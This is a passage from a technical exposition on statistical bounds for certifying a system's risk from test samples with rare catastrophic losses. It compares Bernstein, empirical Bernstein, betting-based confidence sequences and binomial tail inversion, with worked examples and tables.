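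E[exp(tD)] ≤ exp(t²V/(2(1 − tR/3))), for 0 < t < 3/R.

Hoeffding's lemma has t²R²/8 in the exponent. For small t the new exponent is close to t²V/2, so V replaces R²/4. Choosing the best t and solving for the margin, as before, gives the two terms of the bound.

The first term is the standard deviation times √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). It behaves like the margin from a normal approximation and shrinks as 1/√n. The second term comes from the tR/3 in the denominator and shrinks faster, as 1/n. It corrects for averages that depend on a few large losses and so do not follow a normal distribution.

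Bennett's inequality, from 1962, is slightly sharper. It limits the probability that the sample average falls short of the risk by ε to

exp(−(nV/R²) · h(Rε/V)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

*Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) explains that most people use the Bernstein form because Bennett's inequality has no closed formula for ε in terms of δ. Some authors call the two-term Bernstein formula Bennett's inequality. A computer can solve Bennett's version numerically almost instantly, but the gain is modest. With V = 100 in the running example, Bennett's margin is 0.15 and Bernstein's is 0.18.

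Setting the two terms equal and squaring shows where the range term stops dominating:

n = R² ln(1/δ)/(18V).

For rare catastrophes, V is about pM² and R is about M, so M cancels and the condition becomes np = ln(1/δ)/18, where np is the expected number of catastrophes in the sample. At δ = 0.05 the crossover is at np = 0.17. If the operator knew the variance, the range term would exceed the variance term only in tests with fewer expected catastrophes than that. Operators have to estimate the variance, which moves the crossover to a much larger np.

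### The plug-in error

Substituting the sample variance for V does not give a valid certificate. In the running example, the sample variance is 0.04, which gives a margin of 0.10 and a certificate of 0.15, but no valid method can routinely certify much below 0.35 here (the ordinary losses plus the zero-catastrophe limit).

A system with 1.1 catastrophes per 100,000 cases has a risk of 0.16, but a third of the time it gets through the test without a catastrophe and receives a certificate of 0.15, which is wrong. When ordinary losses are zero, the same calculation works for any M and n. The plug-in certificate after a clean test is M ln(1/δ)/(3n), and a system whose risk is just above that figure has a clean test with probability of about δ^(1/3). This is 37% for δ = 0.05 and 10% for δ = 0.001. The 10% is a hundred times the error probability the tester promised, and this ratio grows as the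 tester asks for more confidence.

Langford described the mistake in a blog post, *The Missing Bound*, after Sham Kakade pointed out to him that the literature had no bound based on the observed variance. He wrote that many people inserted the observed variance into Bennett's inequality anyway, mostly without trouble. He thought this dangerous in machine learning, where the aim is usually a predictor with no loss, because a sample with no loss has zero observed variance. He also rejected inserting the largest variance that the range allows, which is valid but always gives a worse bound than Hoeffding's.

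Evaluations of language models still contain a version of this error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines error bars based on the central limit theorem, which use the sample variance and have no range term. If a model answers every question correctly, the error bar has zero length, as happened on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. A model that fails 1% of the time would get all 20 right in 82% of tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulations spread the true accuracy evenly between 0 and 1, so this figure mostly reflects models whose failures are not rare.

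### Bounding the variance first

To get a valid bound, the tester needs an upper limit on the true variance to insert into Bernstein's inequality. Langford suggested getting this limit from McDiarmid's inequality, but he called the method clumsy, and it is also too weak. In a similar argument that Seldin sets as an exercise, the tester pairs up the cases, applies Hoeffding's inequality to the squared differences within pairs, and inserts the resulting limit into Bernstein's inequality. The margin then contains a term that shrinks only as n^(−3/4), and in the running example it comes to 6.8.

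In May 2007 Csaba Szepesvári replied under Langford's post that he, Jean-Yves Audibert and Rémi Munos had already proved a better bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and sample variance V̂, their margin is

√(2V̂ ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n.

Audibert's later account, *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), compares the empirical Bernstein bound with Bernstein's inequality. Estimating the variance changes ln(1/δ) to ln(3/δ) and the factor 1/3 in the last term to 3. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, found a different proof with better constants. Most people now use their version.

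Their proof starts from the sample variance, written as a sum over pairs of cases:

V̂ = Σ(Zᵢ − Zⱼ)²/(n(n − 1)), summed over i < j,

where Zᵢ is the loss on case i, between 0 and 1. Its expected value is the true variance V. Maurer and Pontil then ask how far the tester could lower nV̂ by changing a single case. The answer is never more than 1. More importantly, if we square the largest possible reduction for each case and add up the squares, the total is at most nV̂ · n/(n − 1). When the sample variance is small, then, no case has much influence on it. Functions with this property are called *self-bounding*, and an earlier theorem of Maurer's gives for them

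P(V − V̂ > s) ≤ exp(−(n − 1)s²/(2V)).

The V in the denominator is what McDiarmid's inequality lacks. The smaller the true variance, the less likely the sample variance is to fall short of it by a given amount. Setting the right side equal to δ gives

V − √V · √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) ≤ V̂,

which is a quadratic inequality in the standard deviation √V. Solving it, and simplifying slightly, gives a limit on the true standard deviation:

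√V ≤ √V̂ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of two statements fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Maurer and Pontil allow δ/2 for the limit on the standard deviation and δ/2 for Bernstein's inequality, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ) in both. Inserting the first into the second adds a term of at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Together with Bernstein's own ln(2/δ)/(3n), this gives

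risk ≤ empirical risk + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

For a loss range of R, the last term is R times larger. Six sevenths of that term comes from not knowing the variance. The proof requires the losses to be independent but not identically distributed, and the tester needs to know only the range in advance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this bound for safety certification because Bennett's inequality and the classical Bernstein bound both require knowing the variance in advance.

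Even with a very large sample, where the range term is negligible, splitting δ equally between the mean and the variance makes the margin √(ln(2/δ)/ln(1/δ)) times Bernstein's, or 11% wider at δ = 0.05. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, note that a careful split removes this excess. The tester gives the variance a share of δ that shrinks slowly as n grows, such as δ/ln n, and leaves the rest for the mean. This would be a mistake in the running example, because the range term dominates there and a smaller share for the variance raises the margin from 0.86 to 0.92.

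Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also prove tighter limits on the variance itself. Maurer and Pontil replace the variance of the squared deviations with a cautious upper limit, whereas Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas estimate it from the data, which at least halves the leading term. But after a clean test the squared deviations hardly vary, so with the default settings the two limits on the standard deviation are about the same.

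### The bound in the running example

The sample standard deviation is 0.2, and Maurer and Pontil's upper limit on the true standard deviation is 86. Almost all of that limit is an allowance for catastrophes the test may have missed. The range therefore contributes 0.861 to the margin, and the measured variance only 0.0017. Adding the average loss of 0.05 gives a certificate of 0.91, just low enough for an operator with a tolerance of 1. The simple form of the Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári bound has a margin of 1.23, though it is two-sided and Maurer and Pontil's is one-sided.

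A single catastrophe in the test raises the average loss by 0.1 and the sample variance from 0.04 to about 1,000. The table shows how the certificate changes as the number of catastrophes increases, with ordinary losses averaging 0.05 throughout.

| Catastrophes in 100,000 cases | Empirical risk | Standard-deviation term | Range term | Empirical Bernstein certificate | Hoeffding certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
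| 0 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 38.8 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 2.77 | 39.8 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 13.6 | 48.8 |

Repeating the earlier crossover calculation with the empirical bound gives np = 49 ln(2/δ)/18. At δ = 0.05, the variance and range terms are therefore equal when the expected number of catastrophes is about ten, roughly sixty times the value for a known variance. If one case in a million ends in catastrophe, the crossover comes at around ten million cases. If catastrophes never happen, only the ordinary losses contribute to the variance, and the range term is larger until n reaches 25 billion. The range term will usually dominate for a system that is safe enough to deploy.

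With that term, the number of clean cases needed for a given margin grows in proportion to M rather than M². A margin of 0.1 takes about 870,000 clean cases, or nine days of testing at 100,000 cases a day. That is less than three times the 300,000 that the best possible method needs.

Hoeffding's sharper, mean-based form still does better than the empirical Bernstein bound on the same clean test, with a certificate of 0.46. But it relies on a crude limit on the variance, derived from the low average. With a range of 10,000, an average of 0.05 allows a variance of up to 500, while the measured variance is 0.04. As n grows, this crude limit loosens the bound more than estimating the variance does, and from about 1.4 million clean cases the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter.

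### If the variance were known

If the operator knew that the true variance was 100, Bernstein's inequality would give a margin of 0.18, about a fifth of the empirical bound's 0.86. The comparison is unfair because the clean test alone can't establish a variance that low. By Maurer and Pontil's limit, the test allows a standard deviation of 86, which is a variance of about 7,400. The margin of 0.18 is below the zero-catastrophe limit only because of outside knowledge of the variance, and that knowledge would settle the question of catastrophes without Bernstein's inequality.

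The margin of 0.18 can be reduced further. Seldin states Bernstein's inequality with a one-sided condition, which lets the tester replace R with any limit on how far a loss can fall *below* the risk. Losses here are never negative, so they cannot fall below the risk by more than the risk itself. The range term nearly vanishes, and the margin drops to 0.08. With a known variance, then, the catastrophe cost M does not enter the upper bound. It enters the empirical bound because the tester has to estimate the variance from a sample that may contain no catastrophe. Using the one-sided condition in the last step of Maurer and Pontil's proof removes nearly all of the 1/3 from the constant 7/3, and the margin in the running example falls from 0.86 to 0.74.

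### Skipping the variance estimate

Seldin's textbook also covers a bound that avoids the two-stage argument. The *unexpected Bernstein inequality* uses the average squared loss on the sample, S, and a number c between 0 and 1 that the tester picks before seeing the data. Its margin is

S · (−c − ln(1 − c))/(cR) + R ln(1/δ)/(cn).

There is no union bound here, so δ is not divided. With c = 0.99, the margin after the clean test is 0.303, and the certificate is 0.35, which matches the best possible certificate to two decimal places. After one catastrophe the certificate is 0.82, compared with 1.28 from Maurer and Pontil's bound.

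The difficulty is choosing c. A value near 1 puts a heavy weight on S, and with ten catastrophes the certificate would be 5.0, compared with 2.77. To guard against a bad choice, a tester can try several values and divide δ among them. The grid that Seldin recommends has seven values in this example, none above 1/2, and gives a margin of 0.99 after a clean test, slightly worse than Maurer and Pontil's. An operator who expects a clean test can write c = 0.99 into the test plan and get most of the benefit, but the certificate will be poor if that expectation is wrong.

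### Where the variance form helps

The gain is greatest when most losses are small, a few are large, and n is big enough to make the range term negligible. Maurer and Pontil observe that, for losses between 0 and 1, the ratio of the Bennett margin to the Hoeffding margin approaches 2√V as n grows, and this limit can be tiny.

Audibert describes a test of *racing algorithms*, which compare many models on held-out cases and discard a model once its confidence interval shows that it is worse than another. On the SARCOS data set, racing with Hoeffding's inequality saved no work and left 11 models in contention. Racing with the empirical Bernstein bound saved 45% of the work and left four. On two other data sets, switching from Hoeffding's inequality to the empirical Bernstein bound raised the savings from 15% to 29% and from 6% to 33%.

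Schnitzer and colleagues recommend the empirical Bernstein bound for certifying reinforcement learning policies whose returns vary little from run to run, but whether it is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality also depends on the number of runs, n. In their robot environments, for a policy whose returns have a standard deviation of 100, the empirical Bernstein bound would subtract 37 points after 1,000 runs, compared with 68 for Hoeffding's inequality. After only 100 runs, the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound is 233 points by itself, more than the 215 that Hoeffding's inequality subtracts, so even a policy with identical returns in every run would get a worse certificate from empirical Bernstein.

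When losses pile up near both ends of the range, the variance is close to its maximum, so using it in a bound gains little. *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024) compares the bounds on such data and finds the empirical Bernstein version slightly looser than Hoeffding's at small sample sizes. The gap looks larger in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which compares bounds that cover 200 candidate settings at once. With 1,000 cases and the largest possible standard deviation, the empirical Bernstein value is 0.088 and Hoeffding's is 0.059. Part of that difference arises because the first figure is a limit that holds with 95% probability, while the second is a limit on an expected value. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 5,000 cases, the known-variance Bernstein bound is about 44% tighter than Hoeffding's.

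Published comparisons disagree about how large a sample must be for the empirical Bernstein bound to be tighter than Hoeffding's. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) finds Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound weaker than Hoeffding's below about 600 observations. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, put the typical threshold at about 200 images for 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks. Different variances may explain much of this disagreement. At δ = 0.05, with one-sided bounds, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's at about 160 cases if the standard deviation is 0.2 of the range, at about 1,000 if it is 0.35, and never if it is above 0.45.

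André and colleagues also found that the empirical Bernstein interval was more than twice as wide as Student's t interval at n = 2,000. The extra width is hard to justify for their data, since segmentation scores lie between 0 and 1 and the t interval was fairly reliable even for small samples. It is easier to justify when a rare loss could dominate the average, because the t interval can then fail badly.

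With too few cases, the empirical Bernstein bound is looser than Hoeffding's whatever the variance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) points out that this happens whenever the range term alone exceeds Hoeffding's margin. Both the range term and the margin are proportional to the range M, so the number of cases at which this happens does not depend on M. At δ = 0.05, it happens with 51 cases or fewer. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) notes that in small samples the empirical Bernstein bound often exceeds the largest possible value. At the same δ, the range term alone exceeds that value with nine cases or fewer.

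## Betting-based intervals and bounds that hold throughout testing

Hoeffding's bound summarizes the sample by its average, and Bernstein's by its average and variance. Testing by betting instead processes the losses one at a time. It can match the zero-catastrophe limit after a clean test, and it can let the operator look at the results during the test and stop at any point.

### A game for each candidate risk

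Take a candidate value m for the risk. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each case, bets that the loss will be below m. If case i has loss Xᵢ, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λᵢ(m − Xᵢ), where λᵢ ≥ 0 sets the size of the bet. After n cases the wealth is

W(m) = (1 + λ₁(m − X₁)) · (1 + λ₂(m − X₂)) · … · (1 + λₙ(m − Xₙ)).

The gambler may choose λᵢ using the earlier losses but not Xᵢ itself. If the risk is exactly m, then m − Xᵢ has an expected value of zero, so the odds are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the strategy. Markov's inequality then limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

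P(W(m) ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ.

At δ = 0.05, a wealth of 20 is therefore enough to reject m. Statisticians call the wealth an *e-value*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true.

The tester simulates this game for every candidate m, using the same recorded losses, and the certificate is the largest m for which the gambler never reached 1/δ. The certificate can be below the true risk only if the gambler reached 1/δ in the game where m equals the true risk, which has probability at most δ. Only that game matters, so the tester does not have to divide δ among the candidates. For a two-sided interval, a second gambler bets that losses will be above m, and the tester splits δ equally between the two gamblers.

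Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) developed this approach for bounded losses in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* and proved that every fair game for testing a candidate mean has this form. Hoeffding's bound comes from an unfair game, in which each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by exp(λ(m − X) − λ²M²/8). The expected value of this factor is usually below 1 even when m is the true risk, because the term λ²M²/8 reduces the wealth on every bet by an amount set for the worst-case variance.

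Betting also works without full independence, as long as the expected loss on each case, given all the earlier ones, equals the risk. Gaffke's method requires the cases to be independent and to have the same expected loss. If their expected losses differ, its upper bound is only guaranteed to cover the smallest of them, by the mirror image of a theorem in Bissias and Learned-Miller.

### How the range limits the stakes

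Markov's inequality applies only if wealth never becomes negative. The worst case for the gambler is a loss of M, which multiplies wealth by 1 − λ(M − m). To keep this from falling below zero, the stake must satisfy

λ ≤ 1/(M − m).

The range affects the method only through this cap. A larger M forces the gambler to bet less on each case, so each harmless case adds less wealth and it takes more of them for the wealth to reach 1/δ.

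Suppose the gambler always bets the maximum. Each case then multiplies wealth by (M − X)/(M − m). If every recorded loss is zero, the final wealth is

(M/(M − m))ⁿ = (1 − m/M)⁻ⁿ.

This reaches 1/δ when (1 − m/M)ⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently when m ≥ M(1 − δ^(1/n)). The certificate is therefore exactly the zero-catastrophe limit. In the running example it is 0.35, the same as with Gaffke's method.

The maximum bet is also reckless, because a single catastrophe reduces the gambler's wealth to zero in every game, and no later run of harmless cases can restore it.

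### Choosing the stakes

A more cautious gambler bets a fixed share c of the maximum. A catastrophe then multiplies wealth by 1 − c, and after k catastrophes the certificate in the running example is about

0.05 + M(ln(1/δ) + k ln(1/(1 − c)))/(cn).

With c = 0.99, this gives almost the same figures as the unexpected Bernstein inequality with the same c. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting bets to half or three quarters of the maximum. That is sensible for most data, but the certificate after a clean test of 100,000 cases then cannot be below 0.65 or 0.45, respectively.

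The gambler can also divide the initial wealth evenly among all values of c between 0 and 1 and bet each portion using its own c. The total wealth is then an average of e-values, so it is also an e-value. After a catastrophe, the portions that were bet boldly have lost most of their money, and those bet cautiously make up most of the total from then on. The table compares certificates at n = 100,000.

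| Catastrophes | Maurer–Pontil bound | Half the maximum bet | Mixture of all c | Gaffke's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.77 | 2.04 | 2.23 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 11.9 |

An operator who expects a clean test but wants some protection can split the wealth equally between the maximum bet and the mixture. The certificate is then 0.39 after a clean test and 0.83 after one catastrophe.

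Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set their stakes in proportion to 1/√(n × variance), using a running estimate of the variance. In their simulations, the betting intervals were about as wide as the alternatives for fair coin flips and clearly narrower for skewed data with a small variance. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) separately compared the betting method with a closed-form empirical Bernstein method on up to 10,000 draws from a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.25. The betting intervals were narrower up to about 3,000 draws and similar in width after that.

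Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, explain why betting does well. They use the relative entropy between the true loss distribution and the closest distribution with mean m, which measures how easily data can distinguish the two. No method can reliably exclude m until n times this quantity is roughly ln(1/δ). A gambler who knows the true distribution and respects the cap can increase the logarithm of wealth at this same rate, on average, and no faster. If a system's losses are all zero, the best bet is the maximum, and the growth rate is −ln(1 − m/M) per case. Setting n times this rate equal to ln(1/δ) gives the zero-catastrophe limit again.

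A real gambler has to learn the distribution while betting. Shekhar and Ramdas show that a mixture of constant stakes loses at most about ln n + 2 in the logarithm of wealth, and they conclude that betting intervals are within a factor of 2 of the best possible width, apart from a logarithmic term. That term is not small here, because at n = 100,000, ln n + 2 is 13.5, while ln(1/δ) is 3. Their mixture spreads the wealth evenly over all allowed stakes in both directions. Stakes can go up to 1/m on bets that losses will exceed m, but only up to 1/(M − m), which is thousands of times smaller, on bets that losses will fall below m. Nearly all the wealth therefore goes to bets that losses will exceed m, which is the wrong direction for an upper bound. After the clean test, this mixture would give a certificate of 1.5, compared with 0.50 for the one-sided mixture in the table, so the choice of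 stakes can matter more than the general guarantee when catastrophes are rare.

### Checking the certificate during the test

A bound for a fixed n is wrong with probability at most δ at that n. If an operator recomputes the bound after every case and stops as soon as it looks good enough, the probability that it is wrong when they stop can exceed δ.

Suppose ordinary losses are zero and catastrophes happen slightly more often than once in 10,000 cases, so the risk is just above 1. The operator recomputes Gaffke's bound after every case and deploys the system once the bound falls below 1. This can first happen after about 30,000 cases if none was a catastrophe, which has a 5% probability. If the system doesn't pass then, it can still pass at about 47,400 cases with one catastrophe, 63,000 with two, 77,500 with three or 91,500 with four. By 100,000 cases, the probability of wrongly certifying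 the system has reached about 12%, and it approaches 100% as the operator allows more testing.

Betting avoids this because of an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If m is the true risk, then

P(W(m) reaches 1/δ at any time) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/δ. Betting nothing is an allowed strategy, so the expected wealth is still 1 after any number of cases. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gambler has reached 1/δ is therefore at most δ, however long the test lasts.

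The certificates from successive cases then form a *confidence sequence*, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are correct at once. The operator can stop when the certificate is low enough, when the budget runs out, or for any other reason that depends on the results so far. The operator can also keep the lowest certificate reached, because the guarantee covers all of them.

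If there have been no catastrophes, a bound that holds throughout testing can be as tight as one for a fixed n. The gambler who always bets the maximum does not need to know n, so M(1 − δ^(1/t)) is valid simultaneously for every number t of clean cases. An operator with a tolerance of 1 could plan for 100,000 cases and stop at 32,000 if there had been no catastrophe. If the first catastrophe came at case 50,000, the bound would stay at about 0.65 from then on, because this gambler would have nothing left to bet. The mixture and the half-maximum bet are also valid throughout testing, and they can continue to improve after a catastrophe. After ten catastrophes, their bounds in the table are 2.23 and 2.04, both looser than Gaffke's fixed-n bound of 1.75.

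For large samples, there are known formulas for how much wider an interval is when it must hold throughout testing. A 95% interval from the normal approximation, which holds only at a fixed sample size n, has a margin of 1.96σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) compares the leading terms for confidence sequences. Many have a margin close to σ√(ln t/t) after t samples, which is 3.4σ/√t at t = 100,000. The smallest possible margin in the long run is σ√(2 ln ln t/t), or 2.2σ/√t at the same t, but sequences that achieve this rate are often wider at realistic sample sizes.

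Chugg and Ramdas also give a new formula that a tester can evaluate without searching over candidates. The expected loss may drift during the test, in which case the interval covers the average expected loss so far. In their experiments, the interval was narrower than the closed-form sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas from about 500 to 1,000 observations onwards. But in the limit its margin depends on the average of −ln(1 − |X − μ|) − |X − μ|, where μ is the risk and losses lie between 0 and 1. This average is close to half the variance when losses stay near their mean, but much larger when a few losses lie at the far end of the range. With one catastrophe in 100,000 cases, the limiting margin would be about 4.5 times σ√(ln t/t).

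In an older method that doesn't use betting, the tester divides the test into stages of increasing length, gives each stage a share of δ, and uses a fixed-n bound strong enough to hold throughout that stage. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) builds a confidence sequence this way from a sharp inequality by Bentkus. In the paper's experiments on estimating means and on finding the best of several options, this sequence needed about half as many observations as the alternatives.

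### Stakes planned for a known number of cases

If the operator knows n in advance, the gambler can adjust its bets to the number of cases left. With one case left, the gambler has no reason to hold back money, because final wealth below 1/δ is worth nothing. Once wealth reaches 1/δ, the gambler should stop betting.

In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) point out that the standard fixed-n bounds follow neither rule. In one of their simulated runs, the gambler behind Bernstein's inequality reached the target, kept betting, and fell back below it. Their method recalculates every stake from the number of cases left and the factor by which wealth still has to grow. They prove that if Hoeffding's gambler does this, the interval is never wider than before and sometimes narrower.

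Voráček and Orabona tested the full method on samples of 8 to 256 observations, with 1,000 repetitions for each size. Its intervals were narrower than those of the earlier betting method. On yes/no data, they came close to the best possible intervals with 30 observations and with 1,000. Student's t gave narrower intervals on some skewed data, but those intervals contained the true mean much less often than they should have. How much the recalculation helps in general is still unknown, because their proof about width covers only the version without it.

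That proof gives a one-sided margin close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) in large samples. At δ = 0.05 this is 2.45σ/√n, about 1.5 times the 1.64σ/√n of the normal approximation. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) closed this gap with a method called GE-betting, in which the gambler imitates the best possible test for normally distributed data. At each point, the gambler tries to keep wealth equal to 1/δ times the probability that this test will reject m at the end, given the data so far. That probability starts at δ and ends at 0 or 1, so the target wealth starts at 1 and ends at 0 or 1/δ. The guarantee comes from the fair odds and the cap, so the interval is valid even though real losses are not normal, but a poor approximation makes it wider.

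Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also explain that STaR-Bets stays wider because its gambler uses up part of δ on samples that reach the target early, including some whose final average would not justify rejecting m.

They compared the methods on nine bounded distributions with δ = 0.01 and up to a million observations. At a million, the width of the GE-betting interval was within 0.81% of the normal approximation for every distribution. Gaffke's interval was often narrower than GE-betting in small samples from six of the distributions, and the two became almost identical as n grew. For the other three, which had low variance, GE-betting was generally narrower. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proved that Gaffke's interval is no wider than several earlier distribution-free intervals on any sample, and Ming and colleagues proved that it also reaches the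 central-limit width.

A randomized version of GE-betting did better and beat Gaffke's interval at most sample sizes. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects m when wealth reaches U/δ instead of 1/δ. This is valid, but the deterministic version is easier to defend for a safety decision. With the randomized version, two auditors with the same data can report different certificates, and an operator who redraws U until the system passes invalidates the guarantee.

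GE-betting is designed for a fixed n. If an operator stops early, the certificate is still valid by Ville's inequality, but it may be wide because the gambler sized the stakes for the full test. The operator can't extend a disappointing test because the formula doesn't define stakes for cases beyond n.

### When the central-limit width starts to matter

The results on central-limit width hold for a fixed loss distribution as n grows without limit. If catastrophes are possible, so does their expected number in the sample. In a test of a safe system, that number may be 1 or 0.1, and the normal approximation is then far too optimistic.

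The table shows the margin above the average loss at n = 100,000. Gaffke's method is a good benchmark because, as Abraham notes, it gives the standard exact interval for a proportion when a loss can take only two values.

| Catastrophes | Normal approximation | Gaffke's method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | about 300 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 1.1 |

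After one catastrophe, the normal approximation gives a certificate of 0.31. In about a quarter of tests, a system with risk just above 0.31 has at most one catastrophe, so a method that reported 0.31 after one catastrophe would be wrong far more often than δ = 0.05 allows. No valid method can routinely match the central-limit width with so few catastrophes. From about ten catastrophes onwards, the remaining gap is modest, and the methods that close it become useful.

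GE-betting can even do worse before then. It starts from the largest possible variance estimate and lowers it as harmless cases accumulate. In the running example, its first bet is only 1.3% of the maximum, and it also bets less as wealth nears the target. On a clean record, any bet below the maximum grows wealth more slowly, so GE-betting's certificate must be higher than the 0.35 that Gaffke's method and the maximum bet achieve.

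## Bounding the catastrophe rate alone with binomial and kl bounds

Gaffke's method and the betting methods come close to the best possible certificate, but they require the value of M from the start. An operator can do almost as well by counting catastrophes. Each case either ends in catastrophe or doesn't, so the number of catastrophes in n independent cases follows a binomial distribution regardless of M. The operator can therefore bound the catastrophe rate p, then multiply that bound by M and add a separate bound for the ordinary losses.

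### Inverting the binomial tail

If catastrophes happen at rate p, the probability of seeing at most k of them in n cases is

F(k; p) = sum over j = 0, …, k of C(n, j) · pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. *Binomial tail inversion* takes the observed k and reports the largest p for which F(k; p) is at least δ. At any higher rate, a record this good would have a probability below δ. Clopper and Pearson published the corresponding confidence interval in 1934, and Langford recommends it for reporting test results under the name "test set bound".

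To see why the bound is valid, suppose the true rate is p. The reported bound is too low exactly when the observed count k satisfies F(k; p) < δ. F grows with k, so this happens for every count from 0 up to some largest count k*. The bound is therefore too low with probability F(k*; p), which is less than δ. Langford argues this with pictures of binomial distributions. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) considered that more an intuition than a proof and wrote out a formal one in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*. They also stress that the bound holds for one fixed classifier. An operator who tested 100 candidate systems and wanted a bound for all of them would have to divide δ by 100, which raises the limit after a test with no catastrophes from 3.0 to 7.6 catastrophes per 100,000 cases.

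The derivation of the binomial bound uses no approximations, so *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) calls it the tightest test-set bound for yes/no losses when independent sampling is the only assumption. At some true catastrophe rates, the bound still fails with probability less than δ, because the number of catastrophes in the test must be a whole number. For example, if a system has 4 catastrophes per 100,000 cases, the bound falls below the true rate only when the test contains none, which has a probability of 1.8%.

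With no catastrophes, F(0; p) = (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so after n cases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. In the running example, the limit is 3 in 100,000, and multiplying it by M gives the zero-catastrophe limit of 0.30.

With one catastrophe, the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = δ. For large n and small p, this is approximately e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = δ, where λ = np. At δ = 0.05 the solution is λ = 4.74, so one catastrophe raises the limit from 3.00/n to 4.74/n. To establish the same limit, a test planned to tolerate one catastrophe needs 58% more cases than one that tolerates none.

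### The kl bound

A computer inverts the binomial tail instantly, but the formula applies only to yes/no outcomes. The kl bound is slightly looser and also covers ordinary losses. Langford derives it with Chernoff's method. Let K be the number of catastrophes in the test. For any t > 0, K is at most k exactly when exp(−tK) is at least exp(−tk), so Markov's inequality gives

F(k; p) ≤ exp(tk) · (pe^(−t) + 1 − p)ⁿ.

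The second factor is a product of n identical terms because the cases are independent. Write q̂ for k/n and suppose it is below p. The right side is smallest when e^t = p(1 − q̂)/(q̂(1 − p)), and substituting this value gives

F(k; p) ≤ exp(−n · kl(q̂ ‖ p)).

The kl bound is Hoeffding's sharper form again, so the certificate is the largest p with n · kl(q̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/δ). When k = 0, kl(0 ‖ p) = −ln(1 − p), so the kl bound equals the binomial bound.

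The same bound holds for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, because a yes/no loss is the worst case, as in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. Kakade reaches the same conclusion in the lecture notes *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds* by comparing how fast E[exp(tX)] grows with t for a loss X and for a yes/no loss with the same mean.

Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022) wrote out the one-sided bound for losses between 0 and 1 in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables in the Unit Interval* because they found it less familiar than the version for yes/no losses. The simplest proof uses a two-sided bound, which leaves ln(2/δ) in the result. They remove the 2 by setting kl to zero whenever the sample average is above p, since a high average cannot make an upper bound fail. After a test with no catastrophes, this lowers the limit from 3.7 to 3.0 per 100,000. An older form with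 ln(2√n/δ) would give 9.4. PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover randomized models, still have the 2√n factor.

### Why the bound shrinks faster near zero

Hoeffding's range-based bound follows from the kl bound by way of the inequality kl(q̂ ‖ p) ≥ 2(p − q̂)². That loses almost nothing when q̂ is near 1/2 and a great deal when q̂ is near 0. For small rates a better inequality is kl(q̂ ‖ p) ≥ (p − q̂)²/(2p), valid for p above q̂. With L = ln(1/δ)/n, solving it for p gives

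p ≤ q̂ + √(2q̂L) + 2L.

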